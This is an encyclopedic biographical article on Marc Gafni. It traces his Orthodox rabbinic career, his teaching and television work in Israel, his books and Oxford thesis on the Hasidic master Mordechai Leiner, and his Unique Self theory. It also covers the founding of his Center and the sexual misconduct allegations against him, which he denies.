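# Marc Gafni: from rabbi and scholar of Hasidism to writer on existential risk

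## Rabbinic training, teaching in Israel and the first books, 1960–2004

Marc Gafni (born Marc Winiarz, 1960) is an American writer and former rbbi who leads the Center for World Philosophy and Religion, a think tank whose stated purpose is to respond to existential risk, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. He and his co-author Zak Stein hold that value is a real feature of the universe and that culture needs a shared story built on it. They see the lack of such a story as part of the danger. Gafni came to these ideas through Jewish mysticism, which he taught first as an Orthodox rabbi and then to large audiences in Israel. He gave up one rabbinic ordination in 2004 and lost another in 2006, when women at his Israeli centre accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denies.

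Gafni grew up in Modern Orthodoxy, whose followers keep Jewish law (halakha) while taking a full part in secular society. Boca Raton Synagogue, the Florida congregation that later employed him, lists devotion to halakha and an embrace of what is good in modernity among its values. A man becomes an Orthodox rabbi through semikhah, or ordination, which a rabbi or seminary grants after he has studied Jewish law. The rabbi or seminary may later disown the ordination, and a man can receive several from different sources.

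Kabbalah is the mystical tradition that took shape in medieval Provence and Spain. Kabbalists describe God as unfolding through ten attributes, some male and some female, whose union sustains the world. Hasidism, a popular revival that began in eighteenth-century Eastern Europe, drew on Kabbalah and taught that God is present in every thing and every act. Its followers gathered around charismatic masters. Jewish Renewal emerged in the twentieth century, when Zalman Schachter-Shalomi brought Hasidic prayer and mysticism into liberal and New Age settings. ALEPH, the movement's umbrella body, credits him with inspiring retreat centres and the programmes that now train its rabbis.

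### New York and Florida

Gafni grew up in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, the son of Holocaust survivors. He attended Modern Orthodox yeshivas (schools of Talmud study) in the New York area, then Yeshiva University, and majored in philosophy at Queens College. The fullest account of the years that followed is a set of newspaper stories that an anonymous blogger reprinted in Existential Epiphany's *Marc Gafni Press Releases* (2009). The blogger seems to have replaced "Winiarz" with "Gafni" throughout. In one story, from July 1987, Carol Brzozowski of the Florida Sun-Sentinel wrote that he was teaching Bible at Yeshiva University by age 23.

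In New York he worked mainly with Jewish Public School Youth, which ran Jewish clubs for pupils at public schools. According to Brzozowski, he recruited by walking into a school with a shofar, the ram's horn that Jews blow at the New Year, without telling the administration, and approaching the children who recognised it. She says he built this into a string of clubs with a budget of $500,000. He also lectured on Wall Street, once under the title "Jewish Sexual Ethics", and led lunchtime scripture classes at a Manhattan law firm. Two women later accused him of sexually abusing them as teenagers, one from 1980 and the other in 1986, when she belonged to a youth group he led. Gafni says that both relationships were consensual and that the second was a "mistake" (Kestenbaum, 2016, *Marc Gafni Defends Return to Spotlight As Backlash Gathers Steam*, in The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper).

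Gafni moved to a pulpit in Boca Raton in 1987, though the date usually given is 1988. Boca Raton Synagogue records that it hired him in August 1987 for the High Holidays, made him its rabbi in 1988 and parted with him in early 1989. Brzozowski found him already working there in July 1987, and The Palm Beach Post wrote in January 1989 that he had left the year before. On either account, he stayed for well under two years. The Jewish Press (2019) identifies his predecessor, Mark Dratch, as the congregation's first full-time rabbi, although Brzozowski thought Gafni was the first.

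He was 26 and wanted attention for the job. He told Brzozowski that the synagogue would practise "orthodoxy with a small 'o'" and halakha with a capital H. Men and women would sit apart, as Orthodox custom requires, but in a semicircle where the women could see and be seen, and women as well as men could speak on religious questions. He called Boca Raton "extremely materialistic" and said that a meaningful life gave more pleasure than a Porsche. That summer he produced a rock album, *Jewish Pride*, which included a rap song about keeping kosher. When Pope John Paul II visited Miami in 1987, he protested in concentration camp clothing.

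The South County Rabbinical Association censured Gafni for "denigrating" other congregations, undermining the local kosher food authority and raiding synagogues for members, according to Friedman (2006) on the Israeli news site Ynet. The association later withdrew the censure. After leaving the pulpit, he started an outreach organisation, the Center for Jewish Living, and told about 250 people at its opening lecture in January 1989 that he wanted "a revolution of Torah values".

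### The settlement rabbi and the new name

By July 1989 he had accepted a two-year post as rabbi of Tzofim (the Post spelled it Zufim), a new Israeli settlement of ten families on the western edge of the West Bank. He expected to leave Florida in September or October, so he most likely moved to Israel that autumn. J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in the San Francisco Bay Area, also dates the move to 1989. Later accounts give dates ranging from 1988 to 1991.

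In Israel he changed his surname from Winiarz, Polish for "vintner", to Gafni, from *gefen*, Hebrew for "grapevine". Immigrants to Israel commonly take a Hebrew name, and Kestenbaum presents the change that way. Schneider's *Charismatic Rabbi Fired for His Sexual Predations*, in the Jewish feminist magazine Lilith, repeats news reports that he did it to divert attention from earlier allegations. The names are so close in meaning that the change would have hidden little from anyone who knew both languages, but it caused trouble in Florida. In 1990 Scott Shore, a Republican candidate for Congress who had belonged to Gafni's congregation, sent 50,000 Jewish voters an endorsement signed "Rabbi Marc Gafni" and addressed to "my fellow Democrats". The Associated Press reported that Gafni had last registered as a Republican. Shore told a jeering audience at a Boca Raton temple that he had not meant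 to deceive voters about who the writer was.

### A teacher for secular Israelis

During the 1990s Gafni left the settlement rabbinate and became a lecturer. Lipman's *Repairing A House Divided*, a New York Jewish Week profile that appears to date from early 1998, describes study evenings Gafni ran for people who would not normally enter a synagogue. At one, in a wealthy home in northern Tel Aviv, some thirty Israelis from business and intellectual life studied a text by an eighteenth-century Hasidic rabbi about finding one's place in the world. Daniel Landes, who directed the Pardes Institute in Jerusalem and attended as a guest, said that they began in "deep skepticism" and warmed up as Gafni questioned them. At the end one of them asked whether Gafni would come back.

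Gafni had founded an institute called Milah in Jerusalem about two years earlier and had just left it to start another, Minad, in an apartment in the Old Katamon neighbourhood. He told Lipman that he was "just basically changing the name tag". Private foundations paid for it, and by his own count it drew a couple of thousand people, half of them religious and half secular. He insisted that he was not doing *kiruv*, the work of bringing non-observant Jews back to observance. He said that the ultra-Orthodox found him too pluralistic and the secularists found him too Jewish. He had also been scholar-in-residence at the philosopher David Hartman's institute in Jerusalem, and some people called him a "young David Hartman".

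The testimony in his favour is fairly specific. Ilan Rubin, a senior Jewish Agency official who regularly attended his lectures on the weekly Torah portion, said that Gafni drew on eclectic sources and did not hold his talks together "just with charisma". In *Snap Judgment*, a column for The Jerusalem Post, the journalist Ben-David (2006) remembered him as a compelling speaker at the Jerusalem lectures, but also recalled that disturbing rumours were already going round.

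He became more widely known through television. From 1999 to 2002 he presented *Tahat Gafno* on Israel's Channel 2. The title, which means "under his vine", is a biblical phrase for living in peace and a pun on his surname. He also appeared in weekly spots with the comedian Gil Kopatch about what the Bible could offer for everyday life.

In the same period he founded Bayit Hadash ("new home", also spelled Bayit Chadash) with Jacob Ner-David and Avraham Leader. Sources date its founding to the late 1990s or around 2000. Most place it in Tel Aviv-Jaffa, but J. Weekly put it in the Galilee in 2003, so the group may have met in more than one place. Gafni described it as a neo-Hasidic community. Its typical student was a secular Israeli who had returned from a long stay in India and wondered whether Judaism offered anything similar. By 2006 hundreds prayed and studied there. Ner-David and Leader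 dismissed him that year over the misconduct complaints.

He also kept up a following in the United States. He taught at the Kallah, Jewish Renewal's spiritual gathering, and spoke at the General Assembly of the Jewish federations. Rosenblatt (2006) reported in the Jewish Journal article *Rabbi Gafni Ousted for Misconduct* that 1,000 people came to hear him at the Stephen S. Wise Temple in Los Angeles on the second day of the Jewish New Year, when Reform synagogues are usually half empty.

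### *Soul Prints* and *The Mystery of Love*

*Soul Prints* (2001) was a popular book on the theme of that Tel Aviv evening. Gafni argued that each person's spirit is as particular as a fingerprint, and he called it a "soul print". He concluded that each person is God's envoy, with a duty to do something in the world that nobody else can do, and that there is therefore "no higher calling than living your story". The book's modest practical advice was to appreciate the life you already have and redirect your energy in the parts of it that make you unhappy. One exercise was to list the ten most important things in your life.

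The idea has a long history in rabbinic thought. In the Mishnah, the law code of about 200 CE, the rabbis observe that a human king stamps many identical coins from one die, while God stamps every person with the die of Adam and no two are the same. They conclude that each person must say that the world was created for their sake. Gafni's version relies on the same theology. Uniqueness alone cannot give a person a mission, since fingerprints are also unique and create no obligation to the world. The argument depends on the belief that God sends each person, so a reader who doesn't hold that belief can take the advice but not the reason given for it.

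PBS, the American public broadcaster, turned the book into a television lecture in which Gafni added stories from Buddhism, Russia and West Africa. Kimberly Heinrichs, who reviewed the recording, considered much of the advice common sense but found the delivery energetic and inspiring. She complained that the many shots of applauding spectators made it feel like a hard sell.

*The Mystery of Love* (2003) is more ambitious and closer to his later philosophy. Gafni blames emptiness on people's absence from their own lives. Its opposite is eros, which he distinguishes from both love and sex. He told J. Weekly that year that eros is the feeling of being on the inside, full and in the flow of one's life, and that a person without it is always thinking "if only I had this or that". He defines holiness in almost the same words: "To be holy is to be on the inside." Most people, he says, have had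 this feeling in sex, which is holy because it offers "a model for living erotically in every area of life". He suggests bringing the same presence to everyday activities, such as picturing and thanking everyone who helped bring the cereal to the table before eating breakfast. He also suggests asking a waitress or a bank teller for her name, which makes her a person with hopes of her own and leaves less room for fear.

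Jewish texts had joined sex and holiness long before Gafni. In the Talmud, in tractate Yoma, a rabbi relates that when pilgrims came to the Temple at festivals, the priests rolled back the curtain, showed them the two golden cherubs in an embrace, and told them that God's love for them was like the love of man and woman. The cherubs stood in the Temple's innermost room, so the passage already connects the holy, the inside and the erotic. But the rabbi uses human love only as a likeness for the bond between God and Israel, while Gafni makes the erotic a standard for the whole of life. He does this largely by defining both holiness and eros as being on the inside, which makes a holy life an erotic one. A traditional rabbi would dispute that definition of holiness, since in halakha holiness depends heavily on limiting what one may eat, do or touch. Gafni took up this tension between eros and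 limits in "On the Erotic and the Ethical", a 2003 essay in the progressive Jewish magazine Tikkun.

By then he was telling his students that they were "dual citizens" of the religion they were born into and of a "world spirituality" whose themes belonged to no single faith. The phrase also fits Gafni, who had told Lipman that he was personally bound by halakha but declined to call himself Orthodox. He called this position "post-denominational". He did not explain in these interviews which should prevail when halakha and world spirituality conflict.

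### Who ordained him, and when

Shlomo Riskin ordained Gafni before 2004, the year Gafni gave up that ordination. Schachter-Shalomi, who died in 2014, had ordained him by 2006, when Gafni lost that ordination. The two ordinations are sometimes misdated to 2004 and 2015 respectively, possibly because newspaper articles from those years mention them.

Riskin led Lincoln Square Synagogue in Manhattan until 1983, when he moved to Israel as founding chief rabbi of the West Bank settlement of Efrat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Shlomo Riskin*. He could have ordained Gafni in the United States or Israel. Siegel (2006) reported in the Forward that Gafni was still studying for the rabbinate at 19 and 20, so he was probably not ordained before about 1980. Gafni was working as an Orthodox rabbi by 1987, and he held three Orthodox ordinations when Lipman met him in about 1998. Riskin's was probably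 one of the three, which would date it to the 1980s or 1990s.

Gafni's ordination by Schachter-Shalomi must have come later, since Lipman's count does not include a Renewal ordination. In May 2003, J. Weekly called Gafni a well-known teacher in Renewal circles but mentioned only an Orthodox ordination. This omission is weak evidence, but it suggests that Schachter-Shalomi ordained him between 2003 and early 2006.

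Riskin has said that Gafni's is the only ordination he ever revoked. Rosenblatt dates the revocation to 1994, which must be a misprint, because Riskin acted after the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published a long interview with Gafni in March 2004. In it, Gafni called for Judaism to restore the balance between the erotic and the spiritual. He replied to Riskin that he had other ordinations and had moved beyond Orthodoxy.

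## The Oxford thesis, Radical Kabbalah and the idea of the Unique Self, 2006–2014

Gafni wrote his doctoral thesis, *The Theology of Acosmic Humanism: Mordechai Lainer of Izbica*, at Wolfson College, Oxford. A library catalogue dates it 2006, the year he lost his Israeli centre and his Renewal ordination, but the university's document on the degree has the date 2008. He most likely finished the text in 2006 and had the degree by 2008, since cataloguers take a thesis's date from its title page and Oxford confers the degree later, after the examiners have questioned the candidate and approved any corrections.

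The author's note to Gafni's *Three Steps to the Democratization of Enlightenment* (2012) describes his Oxford degree as a "doctorate in philosophy". Oxford gives the title Doctor of Philosophy in every subject, and his subject was the theology of one Hasidic master. The note also lists a separate doctorate in religious science, presumably the New Thought teaching of Ernest Holmes.

### Leiner's teaching

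According to Hefter's *The Phenomenology of Affirmation in Nietzsche and R. Mordechai Yosef Leiner* (2024), Mordechai Yosef Leiner (1801–1854) belonged to a Polish circle that made Hasidism more intellectually rigorous. Leiner was the right-hand man of Menachem Mendel of Kotzk until 1839 or 1840, when he broke with him and took many of the followers. He later settled in Izbica. After Leiner's death, his grandson Gershon Henokh published the first volume of his book, *Mei HaShiloach*, in Vienna in 1860, and another grandson published the second in 1922. Opponents tried to sabotage the press. Any argument about what Leiner meant therefore rests on short homilies that his family collected, most of them on the weekly Torah reading.

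The rabbis of the Talmud taught that everything is in the hands of Heaven except the fear of Heaven, meaning that God settles a person's circumstances but the person chooses whether to obey. Leiner held that this choice is in God's hands too. In a comment on Korah, who rebelled against Moses, he wrote that free choice is "as the peel of garlic", a thin skin that exists only from the human point of view. In his account, God hides this because He wants people to serve Him, and nobody could do so if they saw that He was doing everything.

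Leiner saw that this threatened to make religious effort pointless. He answered the question in Ecclesiastes, "What profit has the worker?", by saying that the effort itself stays with the worker, and that God agrees to credit the deed to whoever made the effort. He rejected the use of God's control as an excuse, which he attributed to Amalek, Israel's arch-enemy in the Bible. The right reply to Amalek, he said, is that the fear of Heaven *is* in human hands. He held that God's control is true from God's perspective and that this human control is true from ours.

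In practice, the doctrine matters most when God's will and the law seem to diverge. Leiner contrasted two biblical types: Ephraim, who finds the rule and follows it every time, and Judah, who looks to God afresh before each act, even when he can see what the rule requires. They usually do the same thing, but sometimes God wants something in a particular case that the general law forbids. Only a person who has clarified his will, by testing his desires until no self-interest is left in them, can recognise such a case. This process is called *berur*, Hebrew for sifting.

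Leiner's most notorious example is Zimri. In the Book of Numbers, Israelite men take up with foreign women, and Zimri, a chief of the tribe of Simeon, brings a Midianite princess named Cozbi into the camp in front of Moses. Phinehas, a grandson of Aaron the priest, kills them both with a spear, and God rewards him with a covenant of peace. Leiner defended Zimri by describing ten degrees of illicit desire. In the lowest, a man dresses up and goes looking for sin. In the highest, he has resisted with all his strength and can resist no longer, and then he may conclude that the desire comes from God. Leiner held that Zimri had reached the tenth degree and that Cozbi had been his destined mate since the creation. In his reading, Phinehas mistook Zimri for an ordinary fornicator and applied the rule correctly, but missed what God was doing. Leiner excused Phinehas as a youth who meant well.

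So the law still stands at the end of the story, and even the man who enforced it wrongly keeps his reward. But nobody else can check the test Zimri passed. A man who has resisted with all his strength looks the same as one who only believes he has, and he may not be able to tell the difference himself.

Leiner was already fairly well known by the time Gafni wrote about him. Garb writes in *Jewish Mysticism in the Twentieth Century* that the Izbica dynasty upheld a "more radical doctrine" than other Hasidic groups through the twentieth century. The singing rabbi Shlomo Carlebach, who reportedly came across *Mei HaShiloach* in an old bookshop, made it a favourite of neo-Hasidic teachers.

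### Why the individual does not vanish

Acosmism is the doctrine that only God is real and the world has no independent existence. It seems to leave no room for the individual, and mystics who hold it often tell people to give up the self. Hefter draws a comparison with Schopenhauer, who thought individuality was an illusion that caused suffering and that the cure was to extinguish the will. Gafni began from a similar premise but drew the opposite conclusion, which is why he called his reading of Leiner acosmic *humanism*.

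The argument is roughly that nothing exists apart from God, so whatever is real in a person is God's. People mistakenly feel that their will is separate from God's. Gafni distinguishes being separate from being distinct, so he rejects the usual next step of discarding everything particular about the person along with the mistake. A person can be inseparable from God and still be unlike anyone else, provided that the differences between people lie within God. If they do, losing the illusion of independence makes the individual more important, because that person's will is God's will in one specific form. This would also explain how a person who has clarified their will can act with God's authority.

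Gafni states the key distinction most plainly in his 2012 essay, which accuses teachers of enlightenment of a "false conflation between separateness and uniqueness". The distinction is a good one, since a wave has its own shape without being separate from the sea. But a strict acosmist will say that the shapes are also illusory, and Gafni then needs a reason to place them in God rather than in the illusion.

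Leiner's text partly supports Gafni's reading. Hefter counts 29 uses in *Mei HaShiloach* of *tzimtzum*, the Kabbalists' word for God's withdrawal to make room for creation, and finds that only two refer to that withdrawal. Elsewhere Leiner applies the word to people, who should limit themselves in order to become open to others or to God. This human-centred use of a cosmic doctrine supports the humanism. The comment on Ecclesiastes fits Gafni's reading less well. There the deed counts as the worker's because God agrees to credit it to him, which sounds more like a gift to a creature than a discovery that the creature was always divine.

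### Does the doctrine permit breaking the law?

Critics accuse Izbica of antinomianism, the belief that a holy person stands above the law. Jewish Ideas Daily's *Romancing Hasidism* reports that the scholars Joseph Weiss and Rivka Schatz stressed that the teaching makes possible an anarchic freedom from moral restraint and guilt. It also reports that some later readers went further and compared the teaching to a soft form of Sabbateanism, the movement around the seventeenth-century false messiah Sabbatai Zevi, who broke commandments as religious acts. Early Hasidic masters had seen the danger in treating every physical impulse as holy and restricted that practice to the rebbe.

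Morris Faierstein's *All Is in the Hands of Heaven* (1989) takes its title from Leiner's altered version of the Talmudic saying and gives God's control of events a central place. Magid's *Hasidism on the Margin* (2003) concentrates on a messianic personality who lives at the edge of Jewish society. In the Izbica tradition as Magid presents it, this figure can overcome the law without becoming purely antinomian, and the tradition's adherents trace the idea back to medieval Jewish philosophy, especially Maimonides. Magid and Gafni differ partly because they chose different texts. Magid writes about the school that Gershon Henokh founded, and Gafni writes about Gershon Henokh's grandfather, Leiner.

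One passage Hefter translates is directly relevant to the charge. In it, Leiner calls the Torah and its commandments "garments" that God will shed in the messianic future, but says that in the present nobody can reach the depths of God's will without them. A reader who takes this passage as the rule will treat Zimri as a very rare exception.

Gafni differs from Faierstein and Magid mainly over where the exception gets its authority. Faierstein emphasizes God's control, Magid the messianic figure, and Gafni the individual's uniqueness. For Gafni, a person who departs from the general law would then be obeying a more particular law, addressed to that person alone. This answers the charge of lawlessness in principle but makes the problem worse in practice, because anyone could claim the exception, not only a rare messianic figure.

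### From the thesis to a general theory

Gafni turned the thesis into *Radical Kabbalah*, a two-volume work published by Integral Publishers in 2012. A 2015 paperback printing of the first volume, *Radical Kabbalah Book 1*, has 454 pages. The book list in Patheos' *Publications by Dr. Gafni* presents the work as the research behind the Unique Self teaching and calls its doctrine "non-dual humanism". The new label replaced "acosmic", a word for historians of philosophy, with "non-dual", the usual English term for Hindu and Buddhist teachings that deny any final division between the self and reality. This suited readers who had no particular interest in Hasidism.

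*Your Unique Self* came out the same year from the same publisher, after another press had cancelled its planned edition. The foreword is by Gafni's supporter Ken Wilber, the American writer behind integral theory, which tries to fit science, psychology and religion into one map of human development. The book's publicity text describes two ideas of enlightenment, which Gafni claims to join. The Western idea, which it traces to the biblical prophets and the democratic movements of the eighteenth century, gives every individual dignity and worth. In the Eastern idea, the individual sees through the illusion of separateness and merges into the one.

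Gafni explains the Unique Self in stages. The separate self is the ordinary ego, which takes itself to be cut off from everything else. Someone who wakes up from this discovers the True Self, which is the same in everybody, so that "the total number of true selves in the world is One". According to Gafni, classical teachers stop there. He adds a further awakening, in which a person realises that the True Self always sees from a particular perspective. He writes this as "True Self + perspective = Unique Self", and describes his own case as God "having a Marc experience".

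He explains the stages with a jigsaw puzzle. The separate self is a piece that believes there is no puzzle. At the level of True Self there is one huge picture, and the lines between the pieces look like an illusion. The Unique Self is a piece that knows its own outline and fits into the whole. In Gafni (2015), *Separate Self*, he blames Freud and the neo-Darwinians for teaching that the separate self exists only to survive, and he says that Western democracy rests on the separate self because it treats citizens as rivals who sign a contract for their own gain. This is in tension with the 2012 book, where he takes his idea of individual worth from democracy. He could reply that democracy was right about the worth of individuals but wrong about what an individual is, but he doesn't draw that distinction in the essay.

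The notion of perspective owes a good deal to Wilber, who had argued that people always perceive from some position. Even two mystics who have the same awakening can interpret it differently because of their cultures and stages of development. For Wilber, then, people largely share a perspective with others at the same stage. Gafni treats perspective as unique to each person and as the core of who that person is. He also says that giving one's unique gifts is an "obligation". As with the fingerprints of *Soul Prints*, uniqueness alone cannot create an obligation, so his argument depends on the puzzle metaphor, in which only one piece can fill the gap because somebody designed the picture before cutting it up.

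### Is the universal claim argued or assumed?

Gafni had the idea of uniqueness before he finished the thesis, since it was already the theme of *Soul Prints* in 2001. His theology changed between that book and *Your Unique Self*, from a God who sends each person into the world with a task to a God who looks out through each person's eyes. Leiner's doctrine that everything is God's will is a natural link between the two views.

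A study of Leiner can show what he believed, but not that it is true of everyone. His promise about the garments concerns Israel in the messianic future, and he says that the hidden life the garments cover is found "in the depths of Israel". His exceptions to the law are for people who have gone through a severe process of clarification. Gafni offers Unique Self enlightenment to all of humanity now, including what he calls "the average Joe", and each of these extensions needs an argument.

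Gafni does not argue from Hasidism in *Three Steps*, and he never mentions Leiner. He argues instead from an intuition he thinks everyone shares. People have ignored enlightenment, he says, because they sense that they would lose their individuality, and they are right to object: "We are all special." The teachers he is answering already attribute that feeling to the ego. Gafni replies that it doesn't seem to be a delusion, but how it seems is what the two sides disagree about, so his reply won't persuade anyone who isn't already inclined to agree.

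Gafni also argues that enlightenment is simply sanity. If he insisted that he was Barack Obama, people would call him insane, because insanity includes not knowing who you are. He reasons that people who think they are merely separate selves don't know who they are either, so ordinary consciousness is insane. This works only if the separate self is an error, and Gafni bases that claim on the "eye of the spirit" and the agreement of mystics in virtually every society. Scholars of his own tradition have disputed whether Jewish mystics agreed even among themselves. Gershom Scholem, who founded the modern study of Kabbalah, thought they almost never claimed complete union with God, but Moshe Idel later assembled texts in which they did.

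Some of the factual claims are also imprecise. Gafni writes that the separate self is "directly responsible" for twenty million children dying of hunger in 2012. UNICEF estimated that about 6.6 million children under five died that year from all causes.

The extension to everyone also removes a safeguard. Leiner's Zimri had to resist with all his strength before he could trust his desire. Gafni asks readers to clarify the distortions of the ego, and he warns that communities that claim to have got rid of the ego are often secretly run by it. He says nobody evolves beyond ego, only beyond identifying exclusively with it. But the essay contains no equivalent of the ten degrees and no test for telling a clarified desire from an ordinary one. It also doesn't tell readers to set aside any law, so the question that made Izbica controversial doesn't arise.

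### Reception

*Your Unique Self* won a 2012 USA Best Book Award in the category "Spirituality: General". The website USA Book News ran the contest, and authors and publishers entered their own books and paid a fee for each category. The award is weak evidence of the quality of the book's scholarship.

Zak Stein wrote the most enthusiastic review of *Radical Kabbalah*, saying in *Integral Review* in March 2014 that such a work comes along "once in a generation". Stein, who works on the philosophy of education, later became Gafni's co-author and now leads the Center with him. *Love in a Time Between Worlds*, a later article by Stein in the same journal, uses another of Gafni's books to propose a "cosmo-erotic humanism", which developed into the philosophy the two men now share. Stein's review is the praise of an ally, published in a journal sympathetic to integral theory.

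Patheos also quotes Sally Kempton, a meditation teacher who had co-founded the Center with Gafni, and Richard Mann, a psychologist, who compared the book to Elaine Pagels's work on the Gnostic gospels. Neither was a specialist in Kabbalah, and no independent specialist appears to have reviewed *Radical Kabbalah*. By comparison, Allan Nadler reviewed Magid's *Hasidism on the Margin* in the *Jewish Quarterly Review*, and Faierstein reviewed it in *Shofar*. The Oxford examiners seem to be the only scholars without ties to Gafni who have formally assessed his reading of Leiner. They judged the thesis several years before he published the theory he built on it.

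## Founding the Center, and the misconduct allegations that shaped his career, 2004–2020

In the years around the Oxford thesis, Gafni lost his standing in the Jewish world, mostly because of allegations of sexual misconduct, and built an organisation outside it. He denies abusing anyone, and Religion News Service reported in January 2016 that he had faced no criminal charges in any of the cases. His teachers, employers, publishers and backers therefore had to decide for themselves whom to believe, and several changed their minds.

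### The 2004 column and Riskin's ordination

Gary Rosenblatt, then editor and publisher of The New York Jewish Week, spent three years on the Gafni story and interviewed more than 50 people before he published anything. He explained in JTA's *Deconstructing The Gafni Case* (2006) that he wrote an opinion column instead of a news report because nobody with first-hand experience of abuse would speak on the record.

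The column, published in September 2004 and now in the archive of JTA, a Jewish news agency, described the accusations by the two women from his New York years. One said the abuse began when she was 13 and he was a student. The other, from the youth group, was 16 and staying at his home. Gafni acknowledged a relationship with the first, said they had been in love, and denied forcing her. He said the second was a troubled girl who had made up the story after he turned her down.

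He later told Kestenbaum that the encounter with the second woman was a consensual mistake, which is hard to reconcile with this claim that she had invented it. Kestenbaum adds that the age of consent in New York was 17 at the time, so her consent would not have made it lawful.

Officially, Gafni lost his first ordination over theology. Some months before the column appeared, Riskin telephoned Rosenblatt to say he wanted to revoke the ordination because the theology in the Haaretz profile lay outside Orthodoxy. Gafni wrote to Riskin that spring and "returned" it, to spare his former teacher more embarrassment. Rosenblatt later tied the loss to the misconduct allegations, but in 2004 he reported only the theological reason. Riskin did tell Rosenblatt that many people had complained over the years about Gafni's behaviour toward young women, and that he took the complaints seriously. They may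 also have influenced Riskin's decision.

Several prominent rabbis defended Gafni. Siegel (2006), in *Rabbi Fired over Sex Claims, Defenders Offer Mea Culpa*, recalls a joint letter from the author Joseph Telushkin, the Renewal rabbi Tirzah Firestone and Saul Berman, who led a liberal Orthodox organisation. They wrote that they had investigated the accusations and found them "totally unconvincing". Arthur Green, dean of a rabbinical school near Boston, also defended him, but said he had not investigated and had "no interest in doing so". The Renewal rabbi Arthur Waskow told Rosenblatt that ALEPH and Elat Chayyim, a Renewal retreat centre, had looked into the matter and found no wrongdoing. The three women Rosenblatt interviewed said neither group had contacted them.

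The defenders relied heavily on the age of the accusations. Berman and Telushkin said they had heard no credible report of misconduct in the previous 15 years or so. Within a month of their letters, however, the Israeli newspaper Ma'ariv published an interview with an Orthodox couple who accused Gafni of preying on their 23-year-old daughter in 1994, when he was a visiting rabbi in the town of Kfar Saba. Berman told Siegel that his inquiry had already covered these claims. Gafni generally answered his accusers by saying that a few women and some Orthodox rabbis who envied his success were conducting a "witch hunt".

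### Dismissal from Bayit Hadash

In 2006 a woman at Bayit Hadash told Leader, one of its founders, about a relationship with Gafni. A second woman then came forward, and the founders learned of two more. Leader and Ner-David asked the women for sworn statements and dismissed Gafni in May. Siegel counted at least five students and staff members who accused him of drawing them into sexual relationships through intimidation, manipulation and deception.

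The founders objected to such relations between a rabbi and his students, or an employer and his employees, "whether consensual or not". They said Gafni had sworn the women to silence, which suggested to them that he agreed. His later defence that the women had consented therefore doesn't address the founders' main reason for dismissing him.

Reports differ on how many women went to the police. Rosenblatt wrote in May 2006 that four had filed complaints, while Siegel counted four sworn statements and three complaints. In a 2011 JTA column, *Marc Gafni, Again*, Rosenblatt put the number at three. The police had not acted when the first reports appeared. Later in 2006, after Gafni had left for the United States, Schneider found that they still had not.

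Gafni and his critics agree on the timing of his departure from Israel. He told Kestenbaum that he returned from a trip to America to find the community in turmoil, heard that the police were investigating him and left within days. In a 2015 column in JTA's archive, Rosenblatt wrote that Gafni "fled", which implies a motive that the timing alone can't establish. There is no report that he was facing charges when he left.

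That month he sent his followers a letter of apology. He blamed himself, called himself sick and said he was "infinitely saddened and profoundly sorry". He promised to enter a treatment centre and stop teaching as a rabbi. Most readers took this as a confession. Berman said he was "deeply regretful" of his support and had been wrong to say Gafni posed no risk to Jewish women. Green and Schachter-Shalomi wrote that some women might have trusted Gafni because of them. Firestone, Telushkin and Waskow also expressed regret. Mark Dratch, Gafni's predecessor in Boca Raton, had by then founded an organisation against sexual abuse in the Jewish community. He told Siegel that rabbis lacked the impartiality and training to investigate their colleagues.

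Elat Chayyim barred Gafni from teaching, and the Renewal movement revoked his ordination. Gafni told Kestenbaum that ALEPH had wanted to assume the worst because he was ordaining people privately and it saw him as a threat to its system. Members of Bayit Hadash at first planned to continue without him, but the community disbanded.

### From Utah to the Center

Gafni moved to Utah and drafted a book about false sexual claims. By July 2008 he had a website with a new account of what had happened. He wrote that the relationships in Israel were "mutual and consensual", broke no laws and involved no abuse of authority. According to JTA's *Rabbi fights sexual allegations* (2008), he said that people had misread his 2006 letter as a confession, and that he had hoped it would quieten the attacks and give him time to heal. In 2016 he said that he had written it to calm a "lynch mob" and to take spiritual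 responsibility for the community's failure.

*Mordechai Gafni Is Back, and Going on Offense* (Rosenblatt, 2008) reported that a New Age circle in Salt Lake City had welcomed him. Its magazine, Catalyst, ran a sympathetic profile of him and published his column, "Spiritually Incorrect". He wrote on his website that he wanted to teach as a "spiritual 'artist'" and no longer as a rabbi, guru or formal teacher. The change mattered because the rules his former colleagues had applied to him governed rabbis and their students.

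In *On the Emergent World Spirituality*, Gafni and Mariana Caplan (2011) proposed a framework for the hundreds of millions of people who, they said, had moved beyond the religions or beyond belonging to only one. They compared it to a symphony in which each tradition is an instrument and none can claim to be the music. They counted neuroscience, psychology and postmodern criticism as traditions alongside the religions, and denied that they were founding a world religion. They hoped to produce writings to guide seekers on which questions to address and which kinds of practice to take up. They named Ken Wilber and the publisher Tami Simon as close collaborators.

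The Center for World Spirituality was set up to do this work. Its own web pages, as quoted from April 2013 in SourceWatch's *Center for World Spirituality*, give the founding year as 2010 and list Gafni, Wilber, Sally Kempton and Caplan as founders. Other accounts give 2011 and list Lori Galperin in place of Wilber and Caplan. The Center's version is probably more reliable, although the Center had an interest in counting the famous Wilber among its founders. Galperin was on the board in 2013. Some accounts also call Zak Stein a founder, but in 2013 he appears only as one of about a hundred members of an advisory "Wisdom Council". The accounts may differ on the year because the project started before the Center legally existed, since Holdings' *The Center for Integral Wisdom* dates its tax exemption to November 2012.

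The Center described itself as a think tank that was writing books and creating "new templates for spiritual practice, education, and community". By April 2013 it was changing its name to the Center for Integral Wisdom, and its pages used both names. It still used the new name in 2016. It later adopted its present public name, the Center for World Philosophy and Religion, but the date of that change is not documented. The legal entity seems to have stayed the same, since ProPublica's *The Center For Integral Wisdom* lists tax filings under the Integral Wisdom name from 2013 to 2024. The organisation is small, with revenue of $722,000 in 2024.

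### The break with Sounds True and Integral Life

In 2011, Simon, one of the two collaborators Gafni had named that March, stopped working with him. Her company, Sounds True, had been about to publish *Your Unique Self*. In a statement that Rosenblatt quotes from a blogger's report, she said she had believed Gafni's denials about his past but now had "new and incontrovertible information" that he was having secret sexual relationships with two women, one of them his student. She cancelled the book and said she could no longer support him as a spiritual teacher.

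Robb Smith, chief executive of Integral Life, which publishes integral teachers online, ended the company's association with Gafni, removed his contributions from its site, and called for an ethics policy for contributors. Neither he nor Simon had to determine what had happened in New York or Israel. Simon's complaint was about recent conduct and trust, so Gafni's usual reply that his enemies were recycling old stories did not answer it.

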